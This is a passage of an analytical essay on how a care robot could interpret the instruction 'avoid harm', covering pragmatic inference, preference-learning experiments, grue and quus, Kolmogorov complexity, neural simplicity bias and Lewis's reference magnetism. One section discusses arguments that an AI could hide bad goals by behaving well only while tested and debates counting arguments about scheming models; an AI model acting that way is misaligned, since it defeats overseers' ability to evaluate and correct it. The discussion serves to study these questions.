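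Suppose the company could have said "avoid injury", which fits only reading A, or "avoid harm", which fits A, B and C. The robot starts with a probability of 1/3 for each reading. A literal listener would be certain of A after hearing "avoid injury", but would stay at 1/3 for each reading after hearing "avoid harm". In the simplest version of the model, the speaker chooses each phrase in proportion to the probability that the literal listener would then give to the intended reading. A company that means A is therefore three times as likely to say "avoid injury" as "avoid harm".

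| What the company means | P(says "avoid injury") | P(says "avoid harm") | Robot's probability after "avoid harm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/9 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 4/9 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 4/9 |

The last column shows the equal priors multiplied by 1/4, 1 and 1, then rescaled to sum to 1. The choice of words makes A less likely, because a company that meant bodily injury had a better phrase for it. B and C remain tied because neither phrase distinguishes between them.

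We can apply the same evidence to the simplicity prior from the first section, which gave A, B and C weights of 8, 2 and 1. Multiplying these by 1/4, 1 and 1 gives 2, 2 and 1, or probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. The robot's probability that the injection is harm falls from 8/11 to 2/5, and its probability that showing the letter is harm rises from 3/11 to 3/5. If it follows the more probable verdict, it now gives the patient her injection and keeps her letter private, whereas before it would have done the opposite. The company's choice of noun cancelled A's two-bit advantage over B in description length, which was a factor of four in prior weight.

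That inference relies heavily on one noun, and it depends on what else the robot thinks the company might have said. Suppose the robot also considers a third phrase, "avoid unwanted harm", which fits only C. A company that meant C would probably have used that phrase, so hearing plain "avoid harm" counts against C as well. With equal priors, the probabilities become 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, making B clearly the most likely. But the company may never have thought of the longer phrase, or may have wanted a shorter slogan, and then its choice of "avoid harm" would be weaker evidence against C.

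The inference also assumes that someone chose the words. If an employee copied "avoid harm" from a competitor's brochure without comparing it with "avoid injury", the wording is no evidence against A. If the robot thinks the company is equally likely to have copied the phrase or chosen it, the probability of A rises back to 5/21, or about 24%, and the other two have 8/21 each.

### Experiments with speakers and listeners

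Real speakers reveal preferences through their choice of words. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, paired online workers to play a flight-booking game. One player had a hidden list of preferences about eight features, such as airline and price, and told the other which of three flights to book. If a customer asks for "the JetBlue flight" when it is also the most expensive, her choice to mention the airline suggests that it matters more to her than the price. The researchers collected 2,568 messages from 813 games and set aside 91 games to test their model.

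Their model treats each message as partly a way to get the right flight now and partly a description of the customer's general preferences. They then tested the inferred preferences on new sets of three flights, where random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| What the model learned from | Correct choice among new flights |
|---|---|
| The flight the customer referred to | 52.8% |
| The preferences her words described | 57.8% |
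| Both | 59.1% |

Versions that inferred preferences directly from the words, without modelling how speakers choose among phrases, scored 53.6% and 52.7%. Modelling why the customer chose these words raised the score to 59.1%, but that is still about what a model would score by always getting three of the eight preferences right and guessing the others at random.

Sumers and colleagues had 99 participants act as guides, advising tourists on which mushrooms to pick. Each guide advised 28 tourists, for a total of 2,772 messages. The guides knew what each colour and pattern was worth, and could give either an instruction, such as to pick the spotted red mushroom, or a description, such as that spots are worth one point. Some tourists would visit only the patch in view, while others would go on to one or three more that the guide could not see.

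Guides mostly gave instructions for a single patch and descriptions for longer trips, so the type of message is a clue to how far it should generalise. A literal listener earned an average of 0.79 points on later choices, while a pragmatic listener that also inferred how far ahead the guide was thinking earned 0.94. Always choosing the best mushroom would have earned 1.75. Listeners that assumed a short or a long trip did worse than the one that inferred the trip's length.

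The guides did not entirely follow the theory, which predicts that they would exaggerate whenever that would lead tourists to better mushrooms, for example by saying spots are worth two points when they are worth one. They regularly preferred the true statement, even when it was less useful. A listener can draw stronger conclusions from honest speakers.

More recent work uses language models to fill in what an instruction leaves out. In *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. A user might demonstrate a route and say only "stay away", without saying from what. The system prompts a language model to compare the demonstration with the shortest route and complete the instruction. It then prompts a language model to identify which features of the scene matter, and training discourages the learned reward from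 depending on the rest. The completed instructions included the right one 76.4% of the time. A single random guess would have been right about 42% of the time, since the missing part was either one of three objects or one of two relations (near or away).

That result covers six simple preferences, and in each case the missing part was already on a short list. The sentence "avoid harm" has no missing part, but the meaning of "harm" is unclear, and a demonstration of tea-making would not show whether consent matters.

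All of these methods rely on a reasonable model of the speaker. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models detect when their model of a speaker is wrong. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 built block structures from the instructions of two simulated speakers, Pia and Lisa. Each speaker gave 20 instructions, 12 of which omitted the colour or the number of blocks. The natural guess is that the missing detail matches the previous structure. This guess was always right for Pia but right only 4 times out of 12 for Lisa.

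In one version of the task, builders gained 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for each question. Guessing therefore earned 10 points each time with Pia and lost 3.3 on average with Lisa, while asking first earned 5 with either. The best strategy was to question Lisa but guess with Pia. Gemini asked Lisa 12 questions and Pia 11.75, Claude asked 9.5 and 8.5, and GPT-5.1 asked almost none of either. Yet in a separate version with confidence ratings, GPT-5.1 and Gemini reported clearly lower confidence with Lisa. People in a related experiment asked Lisa more questions than Pia, even though their questions went unanswered.

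The care robot has a similar problem. It should interpret the founder's wording pragmatically but ask what the brochure's copied slogan means. It could recognise this difference and still fail to act on it.

### Language may be necessary without being enough

The flights and the mushrooms suggest that words carry information that is hard to get in other ways. LaCroix goes further and thinks robust value alignment is impossible without language. He models alignment on the *principal-agent problem* from economics, which can arise whenever one party acts on behalf of another. For example, a car owner may pay for repairs she doesn't need because only the mechanic knows what is wrong with the car. He argues that closing this gap in knowledge requires a way to transfer information, and that harder cases require a richer way. Language is uniquely rich because it is *compositional*, so speakers can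 combine a limited vocabulary into an unlimited number of new sentences whose meanings depend on their parts.

LaCroix's argument is persuasive for rules about absent or hypothetical cases. The company can say "don't show her letters to anyone unless she agrees" before there are any letters in the house, but demonstrating that rule would take a series of staged scenes. It is less clear that only language would do. A formal code with enough structure could express the same condition, and LaCroix allows that only some features of language may matter. His argument also assumes that the company has the relevant information and needs to pass it on. The founder has that information, but in the brochure case there is nothing to pass on until someone makes a decision.

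In *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, Badea and Artus (2021) are much less hopeful about stated rules. They argue that any rule has unlimited interpretations, including valid ones that its author would reject. Adding more rules does not help, because those need interpreting too. They draw on Wittgenstein's discussion of rule-following, which also led to a more general scepticism about whether anything makes one interpretation of a rule correct.

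One of their examples is "Do not harm." To follow it, a machine would first need to know what its makers mean by harm, and then nearly everything about how people live and what can hurt them. Even that might not be enough, because new technology creates kinds of harm that did not exist when the rule was written. They conclude that people interpret rules using values that lie outside them and that no further rule can fully express. The danger also grows with a machine's power to affect the world, so it is greater for a robot with access to the patient's bank account than for one that can only boil water.

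Some of Badea and Artus's examples show new ways to comply with a rule rather than new interpretations of it. In early American football, players linked arms and charged down the field in a formation called the flying wedge. It was legal, but officials banned it because it made the game dangerous and dull. Badea and Artus treat this as a new interpretation of the rules, but the players and officials could have agreed completely about what the rules meant and disagreed only about whether they were good rules. Nobody could have deduced the Sicilian Defence from the rules of chess, yet everyone agrees that it is legal. Even if there are unlimited ways to comply with a rule, it doesn't follow that the rule has unlimited meanings.

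If the robot isn't sure whether sending the money away counts as harm, it needs an interpretation of "harm". But it might instead find an unpleasant way to keep the patient safe that is harmless on every reading the company would accept. In that case, the company needs to give it a better instruction.

LaCroix can be right, and so can Badea and Artus, because language could be necessary for alignment without being sufficient. Suppose the founder adds, "by harm I mean setting back her interests without her consent". This rules out A and B and settles the cases of the injection, the letter and the money. But it also introduces "interests" and "consent", which have unclear cases of their own. Badea and Artus are right that the explanations never have to end. Still, the robot can stop asking once the remaining readings agree about everything it is likely to do, though it can't assume they will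 still agree next year.

A more basic limit is that words narrow the goal only if the learner can map them to meanings. In the worked example, the robot started with a map in which "avoid injury" fits A alone and "avoid harm" fits A, B and C. Sumers and colleagues likewise assume that speaker and listener already share such a map, although they point to other methods that learn it or allow for uncertainty about it. Lin and colleagues learn theirs from examples of people with known preferences describing flights. Hwang and colleagues rely on what a language model has already learned.

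If the robot is unsure of the map, it again has two unknowns, as it did with the patient's goals and her planner. The company may mean B and use "harm" in a sense that covers B, or it may mean A and use "harm" as another word for injury. Both explanations predict the same instruction, so the robot needs a prior over maps as well as over readings. Ordinary English text can rule out most maps, such as one on which "harm" means tea, but it will not separate B from C if English speakers use the word both ways.

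## Does simplicity depend on the language it is measured in?

The robot ranked reading A above reading B because A took 10 bits to describe and B took 12. Those lengths depend on the description language, and nobody has justified using that language rather than another. If a different language would reverse the ranking, whoever chose the language partly determined how the robot interprets "harm".

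### Green, grue and a harm with a date in it

Every emerald examined before Goodman's date is green, so it is also grue. The evidence therefore supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two disagree about emeralds not examined by then. The obvious objection is that "grue" is contrived because its definition includes a date. Goodman replied by defining a second term, *bleen*, for things that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise.

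| Word | If green and blue are basic | If grue and bleen are basic |
|---|---|---|
| green | basic | grue if examined before the date, otherwise bleen |
| blue | basic | bleen if examined before the date, otherwise grue |
| grue | green if examined before the date, otherwise blue | basic |
| bleen | blue if examined before the date, otherwise green | basic |

Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a date to define "green" and "blue", and could make the same complaint about our words. Which pair is simpler depends on which one the language takes as basic, because the other has to be defined from it. Counting the words in a definition can't settle the question, because we have to pick a language before we can count.

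The same is true of reading D. D matches A until its date and is the reverse of A from then on, but that description also holds with A and D swapped. In a language where D is basic and takes 10 bits, A might take 40. By the same arithmetic as before, A would then have the probability of about one in 1.5 billion that D had, and the robot would be 73% sure that scalding the patient becomes harmless on the date.

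### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke's example of *quus* looks similar but raises a deeper problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes a person who has never added numbers as large as 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant quus:

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

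All her earlier sums fit both plus and quus. If she meant quus, the answer consistent with her past usage is 5. The sceptic grants her a perfect memory and access to every fact about her mind and behaviour, and asks which of those facts made it true that she meant plus.

She might point out that she is disposed to give sums, not quums. But some numbers are too large for her to have any disposition to add them, and the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers. If she cites a general rule that she learned as a child, the sceptic can reinterpret the words of the rule. Kripke also considers and rejects an appeal to the simplicity of the addition hypothesis. Simplicity may help us choose between two hypotheses about what she meant, but the sceptic doubts that there is any fact about what she meant.

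In this report's terms, grue is a case of underdetermination, because people can check the emeralds' colour after the date, while quus is an argument for indeterminacy. A good prior could help with grue, but no prior can supply a missing fact about meaning. Kripke called the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable", and he looked for a way to keep talking about meaning without such facts. On his account, a way of continuing to use a word is correct if other speakers do not correct it. They would certainly correct anyone who used D, but it is less clear that they would correct someone who used B rather than C.

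### What the invariance theorem guarantees

Computer scientists have a standard answer to the worry about languages. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it on a chosen universal machine, which is a machine that can run any program. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes this as Kolmogorov's attempt to deal with subjectivity in the choice of description language. The attempt relies on the *invariance theorem*. For any two suitable universal languages U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

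|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

The proof uses interpreters. A Python interpreter written in LISP, followed by the shortest Python program that outputs x, is a LISP program that outputs x. The LISP complexity of x is therefore at most its Python complexity plus the length of the interpreter. A LISP interpreter written in Python gives the bound in the other direction. The constant c is the length of the longer interpreter, so it does not depend on x.

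*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) says that the constant may be large but is irrelevant for long enough strings. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) notes that it matters a great deal for short ones. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction* that if we fix two languages and then consider longer and longer sequences, the two complexities per symbol converge, but if we fix the sequence first, we can choose two languages that make its complexities differ by any amount.

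The robot is in the second position, because it has a few fixed readings and someone still has to pick the language. Making the readings longer and more realistic wouldn't help, since only the differences between their lengths affect the odds. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) reports that Kolmogorov expected "reasonable" languages to agree to within hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. Under the robot's prior, a difference of a hundred bits changes the odds between two readings by a factor of about 10³⁰.

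### The same robot in another language

Suppose the first language came from engineers who work with force sensors, so that "injures her body" is short. A second team writes software that compares outcomes with and without an intervention. Its language has a short built-in expression for "worse off than otherwise" but must build "injures her body" from parts. In this language A takes 13 bits, B takes 10 and C takes 12 (these lengths are also invented). The company's three verdicts about falls, scalding and tea still fit all three readings perfectly.

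| Reading | Bits, first language | Posterior | Bits, second language | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: injures her body | 10 | 8/11 | 13 | 1/11 |
| B: leaves her worse off | 12 | 2/11 | 10 | 8/11 |
| C: sets back her interests without consent | 13 | 1/11 | 12 | 2/11 |

The second robot's probability of harm is 1/11 for the injection, 10/11 for showing the letter and 8/11 for sending the money. If each robot follows the more probable verdict, the first withholds the injection, sees no harm in showing the letter and sends the money. The second gives the injection, keeps the letter private and refuses to send the money. They disagree about every test case, although they have the same instruction, the same evidence and the same rule for preferring short descriptions.

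No description changed by more than three bits. But A became three bits longer and B became two bits shorter, so the gap between them moved by five bits, a factor of 32 in relative probability. A had been four times as probable as B, and now B is eight times as probable as A. In general, if the constant is c, the gap between two readings can move by as much as 2c.

Averaging the two robots' answers would give A 41%, B 45% and C 14%, but someone would still have to decide which languages to include and how much weight to give each. *Solomonoff induction* extends this idea by combining all programs to make predictions, with more weight on shorter ones. Sterkenburg shows that it has the same problem, because choosing a universal machine, and so the language the programs are written in, is equivalent to choosing the prior weights directly.

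### Would more evidence settle it?

Defenders of universal priors can reply that the choice of language matters less as evidence accumulates. A prediction's score is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened, so confident mistakes get the highest scores. If a Bayesian learner gives a hypothesis a prior weight of w, its total score will never be more than −log₂ w bits higher than the score from using that hypothesis from the beginning. For a reading with a prior weight of 2⁻¹², the difference is therefore at most 12 bits, however long the learner goes on predicting.

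This works well if the robot can ask useful questions. Suppose the company answers that neither the wanted injection nor sending the money is harm, with a one-in-twenty chance that each answer is wrong. After the two answers, the first robot's probability for C rises from 9% to 66%, and the second's from 18% to 81%. Both robots then favour C and judge all three test cases as the company would.

The answers helped because A, B and C disagree about injections and money. A thousand more verdicts about falls, scalding and tea would not have changed either robot's view. No verdict about a case before the date will help rule out D. The bound on the total score doesn't protect the patient from this either, because the few bits that a wrong prior adds to the score might all come from one confident mistake, which might be scalding the patient. In the brochure case, more answers would also make the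 two robots agree, but each answer would be a new instruction.

### Languages that someone could actually build

The forum commenter dxu makes a different reply. A learner has to run on a physical system, and many of the absurd languages that the theorem allows could never run on one. In virtually all of the remaining languages, dxu thinks, the same goals will count as natural.

That is plausible for D. An injury detector can work the same way before and after the date, while a detector for D needs a clock. Nobody is likely to build a language around one arbitrary date and a reversal, but the theorem doesn't rule one out. In the first language D is only 30 bits longer than A, and Kolmogorov thought reasonable languages might differ by hundreds of bits. The verdict against D therefore depends on what people build, and perhaps on which properties are natural, but not on the mathematics of description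 length.

The reply does much less to separate A, B and C. A robot can carry a force sensor, a program that estimates how the patient would have fared without its help, or a record of what she has agreed to. All are physically possible, and none is contrived. Two competent teams could choose different ones as the basic terms of their languages for ordinary engineering reasons, and their measures of simplicity would then differ by a few bits on exactly the cases the company cares about.

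### The bias of neural networks

We can train a neural network without choosing a programming language for its hypotheses. If trained networks favour simple functions anyway, perhaps this built-in preference could provide the prior. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) measured the preference in a setting small enough to analyse.

They used functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return yes or no. The inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so there are 2¹²⁸ such functions. They set the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. To measure a function's complexity, they listed its 128 outputs in order and estimated how far the list could be compressed. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones, with probability falling roughly exponentially as complexity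 rose.

To test whether this bias explains good performance, they weakened it by drawing the starting weights from a wider range. They trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set perfectly, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance. Networks with the strong bias made significantly fewer errors than networks with the weak one when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

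Even the weak bias made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. That wasn't enough, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, and a bias is useful only if the probability of each function falls about as fast as that number grows. Mingard and colleagues found a similar pattern with small sets of handwritten digits and photographs, using a different measure of complexity.

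This is good evidence that the bias exists and that it matters in these settings. The researchers could weaken the bias but couldn't make it much stronger, and their methods apply to classification, not regression. They also expect other biases to explain much of the success of models such as GPT-4.

Theorists disagree about how far the idea extends. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that the common practice of keeping a network's weights small is already a very strong prior for short programs. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) objects that explanations of this kind have a gap. Classical learning theory has a proof connecting the simplicity of a whole class of models with success on new data, but nobody has a matching proof for the simplicity of an individual model. The paper also cites work suggesting that the bias of a standard type of network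 suits image classification but not tabular data.

Even a complete theory would predict only which functions a network tends to learn, not whether the company means those functions. What the network tends to learn also depends on its inputs. If engineers give it a reading of the force on the patient's body, A may be little more than a copy of one input. If they give it estimates of her welfare with and without each action, B becomes the easy function to learn. Choosing the inputs therefore raises the same problem as choosing between the two teams' languages.

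### Does this make alignment impossible?

Arvan (2025), in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, draws a much stronger conclusion from examples like grue and quus. A language model can meet an unlimited variety of prompts and situations, so it could have learned any of an effectively infinite number of functions. Researchers can test only a tiny share of those situations. He compares a rule of always telling people the truth with a rule of doing so only until the first moment of 2026, when the model gains power over humanity and starts to lie. Both fit all the evidence up to that moment. (The date has passed, but any later one would do.)

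Looking inside the model doesn't help, in his view, because researchers also have to interpret what they find from a limited set of cases. He concludes that no research can reliably show that a model is aligned before it misbehaves. We are left with the way we manage other people, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour, deter bad behaviour and correct those who misbehave.

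The premise is right that infinitely many functions fit any finite set of tests, but the same is true of everything we know from experience. The evidence for gravity also fits a law that stops holding next January, and a friend's honesty so far also fits a plan to start lying when she turns fifty. If underdetermination alone made reliable judgement impossible, we couldn't rely on bridges or understand each other's sentences. It would also undermine Arvan's own remedy, because our evidence that people and machines respond to deterrence comes from finitely many cases too.

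The number of bad functions doesn't make misalignment likely either. Suppose A has a dated rival for every future date, and the rivals take 41 bits, 42 bits, 43 bits and so on without end. Their combined weight is 2⁻⁴⁰, about a billionth of the weight of A. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* objects to the related inference that training will probably produce schemers because more kinds of schemer than non-schemer would do well in training. Similarly, in the experiment by Mingard and colleagues, almost all the functions that fitted the training data were useless on the test inputs, but networks with a strong bias learned good ones when the target was simple.

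This answer to Arvan uses a prior stated in the first language, so it would not persuade someone who took the dated rivals as basic. No argument would persuade that person, and we build bridges without trying to. Arvan therefore has to explain why we should be more suspicious of language models than of bridges.

He does have the beginning of an explanation. He says that models can tell when researchers are testing them, and that hiding a bad goal would be a good strategy for achieving it. "Behave well while someone is watching" is a much better rival than a rule with a date in it, because it is short in most languages and a system with bad goals would have a reason to follow it. A simplicity prior gives little protection against it. But how likely a model is to have learned it depends on how the model was trained and on what researchers find when they look for it, not on the existence of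 infinitely many rivals.

### Kripke's challenge as a test

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) draws a more practical lesson from Kripke. If success on familiar cases can't show that a model has learned a rule, evaluators should extend the cases step by step and check whether the model still follows the rule. The researchers trained language models to add numbers up to a certain length, then tested them on slightly longer ones. The table gives the results for Qwen3-0.6B, a small model trained on numbers of up to 20 digits.

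| Training method | Up to 20 digits | 21–22 digits | 23–24 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| With markers for the position of each digit | 92% | 73% | 34% |

The markers indicate which digits line up in a column but don't specify how to add or carry. They are an inductive bias, to which Barman and colleagues attribute most of the improvement. The same examples led to very different behaviour on longer numbers depending on how the model represented its inputs.

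In another experiment, models received an explicit procedure for adding digit by digit and instructions to write out each step. Qwen3-32B, a larger model, got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but followed the procedure correctly in only 24 of those. With 35-digit numbers, it got 39 right. Correct answers were therefore weak evidence that the model was following the rule it had been given.

These results do not show that the models learned quus. A model that had learned quus would give a definite wrong answer, such as 5, because its rule produces that answer, whereas these models may have been adding with errors. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that longer numbers are also harder to represent, and that their tests don't fully separate this difficulty from a failure to apply the rule. The models are modest by the standards of 2026, and the researchers allow that tools or closer supervision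 might extend their range. Even a perfect score wouldn't refute Kripke's sceptic, since it would still cover only finitely many cases.

The researchers chose arithmetic and geometry because someone can specify the correct answers in advance. An evaluator could test the robot's use of "harm" in the same way if the founder wrote the answer key, from clear cases such as scalding to less clear ones such as letters and gifts of money. For the company that copied its instruction from a brochure, the key would cover little beyond the clear cases, although the test would be most useful on the less clear ones.

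## Do words refer to the most natural property that fits their use?

The two engineering teams disagreed about harm because each measured simplicity in its own language. Their dispute would have a right answer if one of those languages were objectively better. The philosopher David Lewis thought something like this was true. In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983) and "Putnam's Paradox" (1984), he proposed that some properties are more natural than others because they mark real similarities between things, and that a word tends to mean the most natural property that fits the way people use it. This is the best-known version of reference magnetism. Lewis presented it as a reply to an argument by Hilary Putnam that seemed to leave the meanings of all words open.

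### A house with three objects

Suppose the patient's house contains only the patient, a kettle and a letter. The patient breathes, the kettle is hot, the letter is made of paper, and the patient owns the other two. We can then change what every word refers to by replacing the patient with the kettle, the kettle with the letter and the letter with the patient.

| Word | Ordinary interpretation | After the swap |
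|---|---|---|
| "the patient" | the patient | the kettle |
| "the kettle" | the kettle | the letter |
| "the letter" | the letter | the patient |
| "breathes" | true of the patient | true of the kettle |
| "is hot" | true of the kettle | true of the letter |
| "is paper" | true of the letter | true of the patient |
| "owns" | patient–kettle, patient–letter | kettle–letter, kettle–patient |

"The kettle is hot" is still true after the swap, because "the kettle" now refers to the letter and "is hot" is now true of the letter. "The patient is hot" is still false, because "the patient" now refers to the kettle and "is hot" is no longer true of the kettle. General statements also keep their truth values. "The patient owns everything hot" was true because she owns the kettle, and it is still true because "owns" now holds between the kettle and the letter. The swap reinterprets names and predicates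 in the same way, so no sentence built from these words changes its truth value.

A more careful swap of referents also preserves the conditions under which each sentence is true. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* (Williams 2011) describes a swap in which "that puffin" refers to a furry creature orbiting Alpha Centauri. Such a swap would make no difference to the patient, since the robot would still avoid exactly the same actions.

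As Lewis reconstructs it, Putnam's main argument starts from *global descriptivism*, the view that our words refer to whatever makes our whole theory of the world true. This view extends to all words a sensible account of how people introduce a few new ones. A detective who says that Jack the Ripper committed certain murders fixes whom the name refers to, but he relies on words that already have meanings. If all our words get their meanings at once, there are no older words to rely on.

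Suppose someone in the house wrongly believes that the letter is hot. If an interpretation only has to make her beliefs true, we can let "is hot" apply to the letter too, and her belief is no longer a mistake. Any consistent theory is true on some interpretation, as long as the world contains enough things. *Dasgupta's Detonation* (Sider 2022) gives the example of "All cows are mammals", which is true if "cow" refers to jelly beans and "mammal" to a set that includes them all. The robot has a small version of this problem, because the company's three verdicts are a short theory of harm, and readings A, B, C and D all make it true.

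One reply is that "kettle" refers to kettles because kettles cause people to say it. Putnam answered that this is just more theory, because the sentence "words refer to what causes people to use them" contains the words "refer" and "cause", and we can reinterpret those along with the rest, as we did with "owns" in the swap.

Lewis thinks this answer confuses a constraint with a description of it. If causation fixes reference, a correct interpretation has to respect the actual causal links, not just make a sentence about them come out true. Likewise, a bridge has to bear the traffic, and it doesn't do so just because "this bridge bears the traffic" is true on some interpretation. He admits that a sceptic can keep asking what the words in this reply refer to, but an explanation can be correct without winning the debate. Lewis concludes that speakers can't settle how reference works simply by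 deciding how it should work.

### Balancing fit against naturalness

Lewis looked for the constraint on reference in the things people refer to rather than in causation, because he thought speakers' own descriptions usually already mention any causes that matter to a word's reference. Most classes of things are arbitrary collections, and only a few have boundaries that follow real similarities and differences. Lewis called these few classes more *eligible* to be meant, adapting a suggestion by G. H. Merrill.

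Eligibility comes in degrees. The silver things form a more eligible class than the metal things, the green things are less eligible than either, and the grue things are less eligible still. A word can still refer to a class with low eligibility, since "grue" does mean grue. The correct interpretation best balances eligibility against fit with what speakers accept.

Lewis gives no formula for this balance, but a simple one shows how it might work:

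score of an interpretation = fit with use − λ × total length of the definitions

A longer definition stands for a less natural meaning, and a meaning's score is the number of accepted sentences it makes true minus λ times the length of its definition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that speakers accept 20 sentences about fish, one of which is "whales are fish". If "fish" covers whales, all 20 are true, but the definition takes 50 symbols. If it excludes them, 19 are true and the definition takes 46. With λ = 0.5, the scores are −5 with whales and −4 without, so "fish" excludes whales and the speakers were wrong about them. With λ = 0.1, the scores are 15 and 14.4, so "fish" covers whales and the speakers were right.

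Lewis says that the terms of this trade-off are vague and accepts that some indeterminacy will remain. In a footnote, he adds that Quine's undetached rabbit-parts seem only a little less eligible than rabbits, if they are less eligible at all. Naturalness may therefore exclude a wild rival such as D but do little to separate close ones. Lewis also accepts Hartry Field's example of Newton's word "mass", which may have referred equally to two quantities that physicists later distinguished. Williams is more hopeful about that case. Although Newton's use fitted both quantities, we want to say that he was talking about rest mass, which is more interesting for physics, and Williams counts this in favour of some form of magnetism.

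### The trouble with measuring naturalness

Lewis defined naturalness in terms of *perfectly natural* properties, which he expected physicists to discover. Mass and charge are plausible examples. The shorter another property's shortest definition in terms of these, the more natural it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* gives an example in which being charged and being next to something are perfectly natural. Being next to something charged is then more natural than being next to an uncharged thing that is next to something charged. If we measure length by counting logical connectives, the first definition needs one "and", while the second needs three and a "not".

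In principle, this settles which language to use. Williams explains that Lewis faced the same question about laws of nature, which he took to be the generalisations of the theory that best balances simplicity and information. Anyone can make a theory look simple by inventing a predicate F that means "being such that this theory holds" and then stating only that something is F. Lewis therefore measured simplicity in a language whose basic predicates stand for perfectly natural properties, which excludes F, grue and reading D as basic predicates.

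The measure works badly for everyday words. People had words for cats and stars long before they had any for the properties of quarks. Lewis replies that the best overall interpretation need not use the most natural properties available. He adds that the chain of definitions from physics to cats or pencils is long, but the chain to a truly arbitrary class is far longer. Nobody has written out such a chain, and Williams says he has no idea what a definition of shoes, string or sealing wax in terms of microphysics would look like. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a worry that green and grue might both have only infinitely long definitions. If so, they would be equally natural, and the measure would fail on the example that made it attractive.

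The definitions of readings A and B differed in length by two bits in the robot's first language. They may also differ in length in the language of physics, but no engineer could find out by how much.

Williams considers three repairs, each with problems. One is to count properties from sciences such as biology and geology as perfectly natural too. This shortens the chains of definition, but it still leaves unclear how to define artefacts or ethical terms, and it changes our picture of the basic structure of the world for the sake of a theory of language.

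Another repair is to stop measuring lengths and take it as a basic fact that green is more natural than grue. But a theory of meaning has to rank whole interpretations, and rankings of single properties may not combine into a single ranking of interpretations. Suppose we rank three interpretations X, Y and Z of the words "rock", "tree" and "human" from most to least natural for each word.

| Word | Most natural | Middle | Least natural |
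|---|---|---|---|
| "rock" | X | Y | Z |
| "tree" | Y | Z | X |
| "human" | Z | X | Y |

X beats Y on two of the three words, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two, so majority comparison gives no overall winner. Adding up degrees of naturalness would avoid the cycle, but the comparisons alone don't provide those degrees.

The remaining repair is to measure length in an ordinary language such as English, where "shoe" is already short. But the choice of language is then arbitrary again. If French speakers apply "vert" to slightly bluer shades than English speakers call "green", a measure based on English could wrongly favour green as the meaning of "vert". Williams thinks that refinements might solve some of these problems, and that an arbitrary base is tolerable if reference explains nothing important. If reference does explain something important, choosing between English and French raises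 the same problem as the dispute between the two engineering teams.

Even if we could measure naturalness, weighing it against fit with use might favour a bizarre interpretation. Williams raised a problem of this kind in 2007, and Weatherson's *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* illustrates it with a man called O'Leary, who says "The beer is in the fridge". On one interpretation, this and every other English sentence describes part of a mathematical structure, built so that the sentences people accept are true. Mathematical properties can be very natural, so a theory that assigned meanings using only accepted sentences and naturalness might favour this interpretation.

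Weatherson replies that such a theory leaves out most of what people do with language. When Daniels hears O'Leary, he walks to the fridge because he wants a beer and now believes there is one there. News about a mathematical structure would give him no reason to get up. Weatherson adds an example that takes more effort, since someone could insist that the walk is a reply in some elaborate sign language. He and his family, including an infant, left Lower Manhattan after hearing the mayor announce an evacuation before a hurricane, and nobody would go to that much trouble to make a remark about mathematics.

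### Words or thoughts?

Weatherson thinks that "use plus naturalness" is only a useful rule of thumb for applying Lewis's theory. In Weatherson's reading of Lewis, naturalness first affects which beliefs are reasonable. Someone who has seen many green emeralds can reasonably believe that all emeralds are green, but not that they are all grue. According to Lewis, the correct interpretation of people's minds doesn't make them needlessly unreasonable, so it credits them with beliefs about green. Their beliefs and expectations then determine the conventions of their language. "Green" therefore means green without a separate rule favoring natural meanings.

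Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, gives naturalness an even smaller role. He suggests that Lewis could have dropped it from the theory of thought without much damage. He also argues that Lewis never believed global descriptivism, and defended a version with naturalness added partly because he saw some truth in it and partly because he liked to strengthen alternatives to his own theories. Schwarz considers global descriptivism hopeless with or without naturalness. A community could talk about the weather using only "it's raining", "it's snowing" and "the sun is shining", although none of these sentences helps to define the others. The sentences would get their meaning from a convention about when to say them.

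The opposing case relies on letters that Lewis wrote between 1978 and 2001. Janssen-Lauret and MacBride (2019), in *Lewis's Global Descriptivism and Reference Magnetism*, quote a 1988 letter in which he calls his view "inegalitarian-descriptivist" and a 2001 letter in which he says that fairly determinate thought or language "requires reference magnetism". They see no conflict with his earlier work. There he explained what makes whole sentences true but admitted that this left open what individual words refer to, which magnetism would settle.

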